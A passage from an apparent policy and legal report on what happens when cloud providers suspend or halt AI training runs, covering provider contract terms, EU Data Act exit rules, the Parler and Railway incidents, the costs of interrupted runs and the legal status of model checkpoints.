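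Microsoft's standard Data Protection Addendum, which covers Azure, has for years had the longest stated retention period. Microsoft keeps a customer's data in a limited account for 90 days after a subscription ends so that the customer can extract it, then deletes it within another 90 days. But the older Online Subscription Agreement, under which many customers bought Azure, is harsher on customers that Microsoft has suspended. Microsoft gives 30 days' notice before suspending for non-payment. If the customer hasn't fully dealt with the problem within 60 days after the suspension, Microsoft may terminate the subscription and delete the data with no retention period. As at AWS, customers in trouble can lose the grace period that Microsoft gives customers who leave in good standing.

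CoreWeave rents AI hardware to customers that include several leading developers. Its public terms (CoreWeave, 2022) let it "access, read, preserve, and disclose" any information when it reasonably believes this is necessary for purposes that include enforcing its terms, investigating possible violations, answering valid government requests and protecting the public. CoreWeave could therefore copy a suspicious customer's checkpoints and keep them as evidence without waiting for a court. Google can review customer data when it investigates a violation of its policy, but the clause doesn't mention preserving the data. AWS's agreement limits access to what is necessary to run the service or comply with the law.

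CoreWeave's rules on deletion resemble Google's. When an order ends or an account closes, the customer may instruct CoreWeave to delete everything. CoreWeave does so after a recovery period of up to 30 days and within 180 days. The customer is responsible for exporting its data beforehand. If a customer does not pay, however, CoreWeave may "suspend or delete" the account at any time.

| Provider | Can it suspend at once for an unpaid bill? | What happens to the data if the provider cuts the customer off? | Is there a deadline for erasure? |
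|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Yes | The 30-day promise does not apply to termination under 5.2(b) | None in the agreement |
| Google Cloud | Yes, unless the customer disputed the bill in time | Recovery period of up to 30 days | 180 days |
| Microsoft (older agreement) | No, it gives 30 days' notice | Microsoft may delete it after 60 days of unresolved suspension | 180 days after an ordinary ending |
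| CoreWeave (public terms) | Yes | Recovery period of up to 30 days, but it may delete the account for non-payment | 180 days after the customer's instruction |

The recovery period of "up to" 30 days is a maximum, so a period of one day would arguably comply. The 180 days are a deadline for finishing the deletion, and the provider doesn't have to store anything for that long. A customer may therefore have only days to recover its model, but copies could also remain for six months, which is a problem if the model is dangerous and someone wants it destroyed.

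The terms can also change during a run. AWS can amend its agreement by posting a new version, and CoreWeave can amend its public terms without notice. Google normally allows 30 days before a material change takes effect. Google Cloud's change log (2026) lists four revisions of its main terms between February and June 2026, in addition to the September and October changes. Most were minor, but a developer that checks the suspension clause at the start of a four-month run may well finish under a different one.

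### What the largest customers negotiate

CoreWeave has filed two of its big contracts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, with the commercially sensitive parts redacted. They show the terms a customer can get when the provider badly wants its business.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta makes Meta the sole owner of its protected data, which includes files "uploaded, created, modified, or stored" in the service and so plainly covers checkpoints. CoreWeave's public terms also leave customers with all rights in data they create there, so Meta gains more from the agreement's notice requirement. If a court or government demand requires CoreWeave to suspend the service, CoreWeave must tell Meta as soon as possible, where the law allows, so that Meta can seek a protective order before the suspension. Even a few hours' notice would let Meta save a final checkpoint and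 call its lawyers.

Meta also got rid of the broad right to "read" and "preserve". CoreWeave may still access and disclose information to a government body for listed purposes, such as obeying a binding order or investigating a credible security risk, but it must give adequate notice where the law allows. Meta did less well on unpaid bills, since CoreWeave kept the right to suspend or delete the account at any time for non-payment. If Meta fails to cure a breach in time, CoreWeave can also reconfigure Meta's reserved servers for another customer, in which case anything on their internal disks would probably be lost. The number of days Meta has to recover its data after the contract ends is redacted in the filing.

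OpenAI got much stronger protection against suspension in its *Master Services Agreement* with CoreWeave, signed in May 2025, which forbids suspension except on listed grounds. CoreWeave may suspend service if a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction expressly requires it, or if a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand. It may also suspend service for outages that both companies have agreed to, or because of events beyond its control. Non-payment is also a ground, but only for undisputed fees and only after OpenAI has had a set period to pay. A government-ordered suspension must be as short as possible, and CoreWeave must help OpenAI challenge a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction if OpenAI wants to.

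The contract also gives CoreWeave no right to terminate if OpenAI uses the service unlawfully or breaks the acceptable use policy. CoreWeave's only remedy is to have OpenAI cover the resulting claims against CoreWeave. This is a serious problem for Heim and colleagues' plan to have providers enforce rules on AI development through their terms of service, because CoreWeave has given up that power over one of the world's leading developers. Other large developers may have similar terms, but most such contracts are confidential.

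OpenAI also has unusually strong protection after termination. CoreWeave has to keep providing the service for a transition period while OpenAI keeps paying, regardless of which side ends the contract or why. The length of that period and a condition that applies when the cause was an unpaid bill are redacted in the filing. In principle, OpenAI could use the transition period to finish a stage of training and move its checkpoints elsewhere before losing access to the machines.

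When the service ends, CoreWeave must follow a "zero retention policy" unless the law requires otherwise. This protects OpenAI's secrets, but it also means CoreWeave shouldn't keep a copy for a later investigation. The contract makes a partial exception for security incidents, such as an unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, after which CoreWeave must preserve the related records and other evidence. CoreWeave also has no right to look through OpenAI's data to find out whether any special legal requirements apply to that data.

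This distributes power awkwardly. A provider has hardly any discretion over at least one frontier developer and the most over small developers, who are the least likely to be training the most capable models and the least able to afford a second copy of their checkpoints.

### The EU's exit rules

The EU Data Act gives customers leaving a cloud provider rights that don't depend on their bargaining power. Its rules on switching have applied since 12 September 2025 and cover providers with customers in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Google added a section on the Act to its service terms on 9 September, according to Google Cloud's change log.

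Article 25 of the Act sets minimum terms for the contract. The contract can't require more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to move to another provider or to its own machines. After the notice period, the provider has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify why 30 days is technically unfeasible. During the move, the contract stays in force, and the provider must help the customer and keep the service running. The customer then gets at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. After that, the provider must erase all of the data if the switch succeeded.

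The Act applies these rights to "exportable data", which includes the input and output data that a customer's use of the service generates, directly or indirectly. The term excludes material protected as the intellectual property or trade secrets of the provider or third parties. A developer's own checkpoints should qualify as exportable data.

These rules probably do little for a customer whose contract the provider has already terminated. The process starts with the customer's notice and assumes that the contract is still running. The Act has no equivalent process for when the provider ends the contract, and even the duty to erase depends on a successful switch. A developer cut off at a government's request therefore can't rely on Article 25 to recover its checkpoints or ensure that the provider destroys them.

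A suspended customer has a better argument because its contract still exists. It could give notice to switch and demand that the provider help it export the checkpoints. The Act doesn't clearly settle whether a provider can refuse while the customer owes money or is under investigation, so a court would have to decide. The provider could also terminate the contract before the switch begins. If AWS suspends a customer on day 0 and the customer gives two months' notice that day, the transition begins around day 60, but AWS's contract allows it to terminate on day 30. The customer would then lose the right to switch unless AWS had agreed to a shorter notice period or a court held that the right survives termination.

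The right can be narrow in practice. Under the addendum that CoreWeave (2025) published to comply with the Act, a customer in the European Economic Area can leave on two months' notice but still owes every fee for the full original term. The customer must also export or delete all its data before the termination date, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's 30-day retrieval period after the transition. The addendum excludes services that CoreWeave has customised for the customer. This exclusion looks wider than the law allows, because the Act as adopted in 2023 relaxes some duties for custom-built services but not the contract terms required by Article 25. The exclusion matters for large training runs because their clusters are often built to order.

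### Parler and Railway

The best-known test of AWS's suspension clause involved the social network Parler. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account at the end of the next day. AWS had sent Parler 98 posts that it considered incitement to violence, and had concluded that Parler couldn't moderate such content effectively. AWS promised to preserve all of Parler's data so that Parler could move it to its own servers, and offered to help with the move.

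Parler sued, arguing among other things that AWS owed it 30 days' notice. On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service. Parler had not denied breaching the agreement, which at the time let AWS suspend or terminate immediately for a breach. Parler came back online with another host about five weeks after losing its AWS service. Under the 2026 agreement, AWS must wait 30 days after suspending a customer with a fixable problem before it can terminate on that ground.

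AWS's offer to Parler went beyond the current suspension clause, which suggests that a provider may treat a customer's data better than its contract requires. But Parler was a famous customer with a lawsuit coming, and a company that expects to be sued has its own reasons to keep the relevant data, so a small developer might not get the same offer.

The offer is also a worrying precedent for dangerous models. AWS objected to hosting Parler's posts but was willing to return all of them, including those it thought incited violence. That was reasonable because many people had already seen the posts. But if a provider halted a training run because the model itself was dangerous, returning the weights to the customer would defeat the purpose.

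On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs software for other businesses. Railway says it had done nothing wrong. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in *Incident Report* that Google suspended the account incorrectly and without warning, as part of an automated action that affected many customers. Google has not publicly explained the suspension, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026).

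Google reversed the decision quickly. Railway's monitoring detected failures at 22:10 UTC, and the company had access to its account again by 22:29. But the machines were still stopped and the network disks were inaccessible. The first disk came back at 23:09 and the last at 23:54, and the machines only began to recover at 01:30. The outage lasted about eight hours. Khanduri and De Arkland put the suspension at 22:20, which doesn't fit the earlier failures in their own timeline, but either way Railway waited far longer for its data than for its account.

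Railway's network disks survived intact. A training run would have lost more, since even a mistaken suspension that the provider reverses within 20 minutes could destroy every update since the last checkpoint in network storage. Google's terms require a reasonable belief for some kinds of immediate suspension, so a customer might be able to show that a careless suspension breached the contract. The customer would still have to overcome the limits on liability.

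Railway's own customers had the least control. Their backups existed, but they could reach them only through Railway's dashboard and interface, which were both down. A developer that rents accelerators through an intermediary is in the same position, because its contract is with the intermediary, and the company holding its checkpoints may not know it exists. AWS's agreement explicitly gives third parties almost no rights. If AWS suspends the intermediary, the developer can't pay the overdue bill to lift the suspension or ask for the 30-day retrieval period. It has to wait for the dispute between the other two companies to end, and its checkpoints may be gone by then.

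## What does it cost to interrupt and resume a run?

A halt costs the customer far more in computer time than in storage. One checkpoint of a large model costs a few hundred dollars a month to keep, while the machines that produced it cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour. The total cost depends mostly on how long those machines sit idle and whether the checkpoints survive.

### The parts of the cost

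Engineers already have a way to count the cost of a crash. NVIDIA, writing about its DGX Cloud service, starts with the time that training pauses to save checkpoints. It then adds the time each error wastes, which covers noticing the fault, repeating lost work, shutting down and restarting. After a crash the customer still has its machines and files. After a halt it may have neither, so the formula needs more terms:

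cost = P × (W + R + I) + S + T + A + D

- P is the hourly price of the whole cluster.
- W is the work done since the last surviving checkpoint, in hours.
- R is the restart time, in hours.
- I is the time that reserved machines stand idle while the customer pays for them, in hours.
- S is the price of storing the files during the halt.
- T is the price of transferring them to another provider.
- A is the cost of adapting the run to different machines.
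- D is whatever the customer loses because its model arrives late.

The formula leaves out the cost of saving checkpoints, because the customer pays that with or without a halt. A customer that moves to another provider pays the new provider's price for W and R, since it repeats the work there. I is zero if the provider stops charging during the halt, though AWS's terms don't require AWS to do so.

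### A worked example

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 accelerators at $2.50 an hour each, or $50,000 an hour for the cluster. The developer saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, which *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery from crashes, gives as the typical interval. A halt at a random moment then destroys an average of 15 minutes of work, worth $12,500. If the developer has to pay for the idle cluster, a 30-day halt costs $36 million. Repeating a 60-day run costs $72 million.

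Prices in late 2026 are higher than $2.50. Customers of specialist AI clouds were paying $2.74 an hour in mid-October for the H100, an older NVIDIA accelerator still in wide use, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. AWS charges $5.97 for an H100 in a prepaid block, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). For the much newer B300, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $10.85 in late November.

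| Price per accelerator-hour | One hour of the cluster | 15 minutes of lost work | 30 idle days | Repeating a 60-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (assumed) | $50,000 | $12,500 | $36 million | $72 million |
| $2.74 (H100, October transactions) | $54,800 | $13,700 | $39.5 million | $78.9 million |
| $5.97 (H100, AWS prepaid) | $119,400 | $29,850 | $86 million | $172 million |
| $10.85 (B300, November) | $217,000 | $54,250 | $156 million | $312 million |

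The B300 row overstates the cost of training the same model, because a B300 does more work per hour than an H100 and the developer would need fewer. Large customers on long contracts probably also pay less than these prices. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median posted price of only $5.45 for the newest accelerators in November 2026, but that group includes a cheap gaming card. The $2.74 figure seems the most realistic for an H100 cluster, and the rest of the section uses it.

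Storing and transferring checkpoints costs very little compared with running the cluster. AWS's list price for standard object storage in its main US regions has long been about $0.023 per gigabyte per month, so a 14 TB checkpoint costs about $320 a month to store. Sending it out over the internet costs about $1,240, at the long-standing rates of $0.09 per gigabyte for the first 10 TB and $0.085 after that. Running the cluster costs as much as the month of storage in 21 seconds, and as much as the transfer in 81 seconds. Storing 100 such checkpoints would cost about $30,000 a month, as much as running the cluster for a little over half an hour.

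The transfer may even be free. Since 2024, AWS and Google have waived the fee for customers who apply to leave entirely, and from 12 January 2027 the EU Data Act bans charges for switching providers. A provider therefore saves almost nothing by deleting a checkpoint to cut storage costs.

### How often runs stop, and how fast they recover

Large training runs often stop without a provider halting them. Meta reported in 2024 that training Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators was interrupted unexpectedly about once every three hours. That figure was long the standard reference, but newer reports include more detail about what happens after each stop.

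The most detailed account is Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, an AI developer, trained a 501-billion-weight model on 6,144 accelerators over 21.9 days, and used the cluster for other things for 1.7 of those days. In the remaining 20.2 days, the run recovered from 103 interruptions, about one every five hours. The median time to the first new training step was 9.7 minutes. The machines then needed a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of normal speed, so Reflection puts a typical full restart at roughly an hour. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before it had finished speeding up.

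Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a smaller cluster in South Korea, where 480 accelerators at a time trained a 102-billion-weight model. For most of the run, the team saved a checkpoint every 2.23 hours. Across 23 abnormal stops, it lost an average of 0.98 hours of work per stop, close to the expected half-interval. Reloading the checkpoint and data took a median of 31 minutes. Median total downtime was 1.9 hours when the software restarted the run by itself and 3.3 hours when a person had to restart it. The longest downtime with a manual restart was 53 hours.

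Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a recurring job on about 32,000 accelerators in Meta's clusters spent 95–97% of its time on effective training. At about 100,000 accelerators, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery of up to 10 minutes, which would leave only 44% of the time for effective training. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that a mid-sized, three-month job spent up to 97% of its time on effective training.

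| Source | Accelerators | How often the run stopped | Time to recover | Share of time on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 480 | Every 56 hours | 1.9 to 3.3 hours (medians) | Not reported |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 6,144 | Every 5 hours | 9.7 minutes to the first step, about an hour in all | 77%, rising to 92% after fixes |
| Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | Not reported for this run | Not reported for this run | Up to 97% |
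| Salpekar and colleagues, current system | About 32,000 | 2.3 times a day per 1,000 servers | Not reported | 95–97% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, same method scaled up | About 100,000 | Every 18 minutes | Up to 10 minutes | 44% |

The companies count differently, so the last column isn't a fair ranking. For example, Reflection's 77% includes the days when it used the cluster for something else but leaves out the slow return to full speed.

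Developers also interrupt their own runs. Wan and colleagues found that in 17% of the incidents on ByteDance's platform, engineers had restarted jobs to change the code or data. A short halt therefore probably does about as much damage as an ordinary crash, provided the customer gets the same machines and files back.

Some of the best defences against crashes don't work against a halt. Salpekar and colleagues raise the 44% to 80% by splitting the cluster into groups that each train a full copy of the model. When one group fails, the others carry on, and the failed group later copies its state from them. A provider's halt stops every group at once, so none can carry on. ByteDance keeps backup checkpoints on other machines in the cluster, and these have the same weakness as TierCheck's.

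### Why the lost work is usually a small part

Customers choose how often to save by weighing the time it takes to save against the work they would have to repeat. If a save pauses training for δ hours, checkpoints are T hours apart and failures come every M hours on average, then saving wastes a fraction δ/T of the run and repeated work wastes T/2M. The total is smallest when

T = √(2δM)

For Lablup's cluster, δ was about 18 seconds and M was 56.2 hours, so the best interval between checkpoints was about 45 minutes. The team used an interval three times as long, but saving checkpoints and repeating lost work together took only 2.2% of the training time. On a cluster that fails every five hours, as Reflection's did, the best interval with the same 18-second pause would be about 13 minutes.

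Operators of big clusters therefore have a reason to save checkpoints often, which limits W if a run is halted. *PHOENIX* (2026), another paper on recovery, estimates that each failure in one large setting leads to about 17 minutes of repeated work, which is at least comparable to the time the restart takes.

A warning reduces W further. In Red Hat's example, eight accelerators cost $55 an hour in total. A stop 58 minutes after the last save wastes $53 without a warning, but $9 if the software saves during a ten-minute grace period.

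### Moving a run to another provider

If the dispute drags on, the customer may want to continue the run elsewhere, but it would first have to find the machines. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that half the providers SemiAnalysis asked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026 were completely sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Judging by prices, the shortage hadn't eased much by the autumn. Finding 20,000 accelerators at short notice could easily take months, and the customer might still be paying the old provider during that time.

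The transfer can also be much slower than the three hours that 14 TB takes on a 10-gigabit line. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil-language model whose developers copied checkpoints off a rented machine during training. Each copy of about 33 GB took 30 to 70 minutes. At that speed, 14 TB would take 9 to 21 days.

Once the files arrive, the software has to regroup the checkpoint's shards if the new cluster has a different layout. Modern systems can do this well. Reflection used five layouts of its training machines during its reinforcement learning stage without losing any training state. But Wan and colleagues list badly configured regrouping among the reasons that ByteDance's jobs hung.

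Changing accelerators is harder. When Reflection moved to Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation that includes the B300, it found that a key piece of software gave incorrect results when one of the model's dimensions was 256, so it reduced the dimension to 128. Reflection could do this because it was still experimenting with early versions. A customer with a half-trained model would lose much of the training if it changed the model's shape, so it would have to repair or replace the software. Moving from NVIDIA hardware to another company's chips would probably mean rewriting much more software.

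Correct software can still give slightly different numbers on different hardware, so Reflection compares the model's error on the old and new clusters step by step and tests whether the differences average out to zero. It also found that the same random seed can produce different random numbers on different generations of hardware.

Software versions matter too. Reflection freezes its code before a long run and packages everything the job needs into one image. If the customer keeps its only copy of that image with the provider, a halt can cut off access to both the image and the checkpoints. Moving to a new cluster can also cause delays. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a run that took more than eight hours just to start, because 60 machines reading small pieces of data at once overwhelmed the storage system. Tests on two to four machines hadn't revealed the problem. Staff from several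 companies worked together to get the start-up time below eight minutes. A customer that has to change providers quickly may not have that help.

The run also needs the same prepared dataset, in the same order, because the position saved in the checkpoint is only valid for that dataset. The dataset can be much larger than the checkpoint. Reflection trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, or about 95 TB at four bytes each, which is roughly 12 times the size of its 7.7 TB checkpoint. Sending that much data out of AWS would cost about $7,500 at list prices. Without the original data and code, the customer can still use the model or train it further on other data, but can't continue the planned run.

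Customers can also overlook smaller files. For much of the Agaram run, the automatic copying missed the logs and measurements, so they existed only on the rented machine. A provider that returns "the checkpoint" after a halt could leave out the same records.

No one seems to have published the full cost of an unplanned move, but a rough estimate is possible. Testing the run on 1,000 H100s for a week before restarting at full scale costs about $460,000 plus the engineers' time. Renting all 20,000 from the first day and leaving them idle while the engineers work costs $9.2 million for the week. Fixing problems at a small scale first therefore saves money, although some appear only on the full cluster, as the storage failure in South Korea did.

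### When the halt was a mistake

The table below applies the formula to four halts of the same 20,000-accelerator run at $2.74 an hour. It leaves out the cost of delay, which depends on the customer's business and could be larger than all the other costs.

| What happens | Main costs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The provider reverses the halt after an hour | 15 minutes of work, an idle hour and an hour to restart | About $120,000 |
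| The halt lasts 30 days and the customer keeps paying | 30 idle days | About $39.5 million |
| The provider stops charging and the customer moves | A week of tests, a restart and one transfer | About $530,000 |
| The provider deletes every checkpoint on day 60 | Repeating 60 days of training | About $79 million |

A wrongful halt is largely recoverable in the first three cases because the customer still has the model. The provider can refund the idle charges, and the run can continue from where it stopped. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) found that a small language model resumed from a full checkpoint matched an uninterrupted one exactly. For a small image model, rebuilding the data order in each session added a little noise. These models were tiny, but Reflection's 103 recoveries show that a large run can also resume many times and still produce a capable model.

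A customer that lost only the optimizer state would still have a usable model. If it lost every copy of the model, it could repeat the run, but would need another 60 days, 20,000 available accelerators and the money to rent them at current prices. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A customer that trained at the October price and started again at the March price would pay nearly 40% more for the same work.

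The second model would also differ from the first. Engineers change the code and data during long runs, and small numerical differences accumulate even if they repeat every change. Salpekar and colleagues made training exactly repeatable for fault tests on single machines, but had to switch off some of the optimisations that make it fast. Even with a full refund, a customer is still months behind and may end up with a worse model.

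The loss from deleting checkpoints grows throughout a run, including after the first stage of training. Reflection used about 3 million accelerator-hours for the first stage and about 7 million for the reinforcement learning that followed. Deleting the checkpoints near the end of the second stage would have destroyed more than three times as much work as deleting them at the end of the first.

A customer can protect itself against deletion by keeping a copy elsewhere. Sending one 14 TB checkpoint out of AWS every day for 60 days would cost about $50,000 at list prices, less than the cost of running the cluster for an hour. The customer could then lose at most about a day of work to a deletion, worth roughly $1.3 million. Small developers may find this harder if their connection is as slow as the one in the Agaram run.

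The provider usually won't know whether such a copy exists. On these figures, keeping the checkpoint for a month makes sense if there is even a 1 in 250,000 chance that the halt was wrongful and the customer has no other copy. That calculation compares only the cost of storage with the cost of repeating the run. It leaves out the possible harm from theft or misuse, which could matter much more than either cost if the model is dangerous.

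## Who owns a partly trained model, and who else has a claim on it?

It isn't clear that anyone can own the checkpoint from the 60-day run in the earlier example, though repeating the run would cost about $79 million. A cloud contract usually settles ownership between the provider and the customer in the customer's favour, but it doesn't settle the claims of people who didn't sign it, such as a lender, a bankruptcy trustee or a songwriter whose lyrics were in the training data.

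Custody, ownership and the right to use a model can belong to different companies. A provider that halts a run has custody of the files but normally no right to run the model, while the customer may own the model but be unable to access it. Another company may have only a licence to use it. These roles can also overlap. Microsoft rents computers to OpenAI, owns a large stake in it, and announced in October 2025 that it would keep rights to use OpenAI's models through 2032.

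### What the law protects

Trade secret law fits unpublished weights best. In the United States it covers information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Storing the weights on rented machines shouldn't forfeit this protection if the provider has a duty of confidentiality. But the law only forbids acquiring, using or disclosing a secret improperly, so a provider doesn't violate it by deleting a checkpoint.

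Copyright is much less certain. American law requires a human author and some creativity, and the Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, that hard work is no substitute for creativity. Developers make many creative choices about data and model design, but the optimizer computes the weights. A developer could compare weights to compiled software, which gets copyright even though people can't read it, but compiled software is translated from code that somebody wrote, and weights aren't. Unusually, English law treats whoever arranged for the creation of a computer-generated work as its author, so a developer probably has a better case there. No court in either country appears to have decided the question.

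Even if copyright applies to the weights, it mainly stops other people from copying them. A customer's protection against deletion therefore comes mostly from its contract, which has the gaps described earlier.

American customers may also be able to sue for conversion, the civil wrong of taking or withholding someone's property. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), an insurance company ended its agreement with an agent, took back the computer system it had leased to him and cut him off from his data on it. New York's highest court held that he could sue for conversion even though the data was electronic. A customer locked out of its checkpoints is in a similar position, although the provider would rely on the contract's limits on liability.

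### Whether a model contains its training data

Owners of training data usually claim that a model contains copies of their work, not that they own the model. If it does, keeping or distributing it could be unlawful. In November 2025, two courts reached opposite conclusions within a week of each other on whether a model contains copies.

The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. Getty Images, a stock photo agency, dropped its main claim about the training itself for jurisdictional reasons, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. It kept a claim about the model as an object. The European Audiovisual Observatory sets out what Getty had to prove:

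- Somebody had imported the model into the UK, or had possessed, sold or hired it out there.
- The model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy".
- Stability knew or had reason to believe that it was an infringing copy.

According to CMS, the judge accepted that a model can in principle be an article. But she found that the weights did not store Getty's photographs and were only the product of patterns learned in training, so they weren't an infringing copy.

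In the German case, GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics and its GPT-4 and GPT-4o models. The court held that the lyrics were in the models because the models could reproduce them. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), it did not think it had to decide exactly how memorisation works. German law has a copyright exception for text and data mining, but *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court applied it only to preparing the training data, not to training the model. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on any infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

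The rulings differ partly because the Munich court had seen the models produce the lyrics without any trickery. But the courts also disagree about what counts as a copy. In 2026 the same Munich court ruled against Suno, a company whose model generates music. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some of the original and still counts as a copy. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says this directly contradicts the Getty ruling.

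Neither of the 2025 rulings is final. The English judge let Getty appeal because the point was "both novel and important", as quoted in Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. OpenAI's case is pending at Munich's higher regional court. American courts haven't settled whether weights are copies. Taylor Wessing found no analysis of the question in *Kadrey v. Meta*, for example.

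These cases matter to a provider because the English test covers possession. A British provider that keeps a halted model clearly possesses it in the course of business, and a letter from a photo agency could give it reason to believe that the model infringes. If the Court of Appeal decides that weights can be infringing copies, the provider could be liable for keeping them. British and EU law shield companies that unknowingly host illegal material, but once they know about it, they have to remove it or disable access. A freeze disables access, so it may be enough.

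On the Munich court's reasoning, the answer could also differ between checkpoints from the same run. Models tend to memorise more as training goes on, so many lyrics may be extractable from a checkpoint saved in the third month but none from one saved in the first week. A customer facing a copyright claim might therefore be able to keep some checkpoints and lose others.

### Can an unpaid provider keep the weights as security?

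A mechanic who hasn't been paid can usually keep the car until the owner pays. This right, called a possessory lien, exists even if the contract doesn't mention it. A cloud provider might expect the same right over the checkpoints of a customer who is behind on payments.

The leading English case suggests that it doesn't. Olswang's *Tangible vs intangible* describes the dispute in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014). Datateam published magazines and hired Your Response to maintain its subscriber database. When Datateam ended the agreement, Your Response refused to release the database until Datateam paid, and Datateam refused to pay until it got the database. A district judge held that Your Response had a lien, just as it would over paper records.

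The Court of Appeal disagreed. An earlier House of Lords decision had held that conversion applies only to tangible things, and Lord Justice Moore-Bick reasoned that a possessory lien must have the same limit. Nobody can possess information separately from the physical medium that stores it. Your Response controlled the database, but that did not amount to possession. Your Response had also asked the court to recognise a further category of property, neither tangible things nor rights enforceable in court, to which liens could apply. Moore-Bick saw the attraction but thought such a large change should be left to Parliament. According to Pinsent Masons, Your Response's refusal to hand over a copy was a breach of contract.

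A halted run is closely comparable because it also involves valuable files that change constantly and sit on equipment owned by the company seeking payment. An English provider therefore very likely has no automatic lien over a checkpoint, and if it withholds the files without a contractual right to do so, it could owe the customer damages.

Parliament has since acted, though probably not in a way that helps providers. The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2025) came into force on 2 December 2025 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It allows a thing to be property even if it is neither a "thing in possession" (something physical) nor a "thing in action" (a right such as a debt), which removes Moore-Bick's objection to a further category. But Yang (2025) notes in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* that the Act leaves the courts to decide how the law should treat digital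 assets.

Weights probably fall outside the new category because anyone with access can copy them perfectly. The courts ask whether a digital thing is "rivalrous", meaning that one person's use of it necessarily interferes with someone else's. A bitcoin passes this test, unlike an ordinary file. The minister who took the bill through the House of Lords gave the example of a Word document, which the sender still has after emailing it (Parallel Parliament, *All 6 contributions to the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*).

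In January 2026, the Court of Appeal held in *R v Lakeman* that gold pieces in the online game RuneScape could be stolen. Lewis Silkin's *Pixel plunder* (2026) explains that the gold pieces were rivalrous because a player who spent them used them up. According to Burges Salmon, the court distinguished the gold from the code that represents it on the game company's servers. A checkpoint looks much more like the code, so the ruling may not cover it.

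A provider's best reply is that the only copy of a checkpoint is rivalrous in practice, since whoever has it can shut everyone else out. That seems weak, because the provider could end the exclusivity by making another copy. The case for treating weights as property would be stronger under the older *Ainsworth* test, which 3PB's *Three Months On* (2026) summarises. The test requires an interest to be definable, identifiable by third parties, transferable to them and reasonably permanent, and a set of checkpoint files could arguably meet all four conditions. Even if they do, McCay (2026) points out in *Digital assets, personal property and categorisation* that the Act doesn't specify what rights an owner in the new category has. A court could call weights property and still hold that nobody can possess them, which would leave the provider without a lien.

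American law probably reaches the same result, because the automatic liens of warehouses and repairers generally cover goods, and weights aren't goods. But a provider can ask the customer to grant it a security interest in the weights, and then file a public notice. Its priority among secured creditors then usually depends on the filing date.

A provider can also get much of the benefit of a lien through an ordinary contract term. AWS, for example, lets a departing customer retrieve its content only after paying. Such a term works well against the customer but much less well against the customer's lender or a bankruptcy court.

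### If the customer goes bankrupt

Filing for bankruptcy in the United States triggers an automatic stay, which stops creditors from collecting debts from before the filing or seizing the debtor's property without the court's permission. That property includes all the debtor's legal interests, such as trade secrets and contract rights, so the dispute over whether weights are property matters much less for the stay than for liens.

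In the earlier example, AWS suspends the customer on day 0 for an unpaid bill. Without a bankruptcy, AWS could terminate the contract on day 30 and then delete the checkpoints. If the customer files for bankruptcy on day 20, AWS would probably need the court's permission to terminate, and deleting the checkpoints would very likely breach the stay. An automatic clean-up job left running could breach it too. If the customer files on day 31, after AWS has terminated the contract, it is too late to save the contract, but any surviving checkpoints should still be protected.

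The stay doesn't by itself force AWS to return anything. In *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the city hadn't breached the relevant part of the stay by keeping cars it had impounded before their owners went bankrupt, because merely keeping property leaves things as they were. To get their cars back, the owners had to use a separate procedure called turnover, which can take months. A provider can therefore probably freeze the files and wait for a court order.

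If the customer wants to continue the run under the same contract, it generally has to pay the arrears in full, so even a provider with no lien can recover everything it is owed if the customer still needs the cluster. If the customer only needs the files, the provider is an ordinary unsecured creditor and may get very little. English law gives providers less leverage, because they can't require an insolvent company to pay its old bills before they supply more computing or data storage.

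Secured lenders come ahead of an unsecured provider. A lender with a claim on all the customer's assets should have a claim on the checkpoints, and could eventually have them sold. Enforcing that claim is hard in practice because the provider has the only copy, and a buyer would also need the code, the dataset and a very large cluster to finish training the model. The lender therefore has a strong reason to make the provider keep everything, and should write to it as soon as it learns of the halt.

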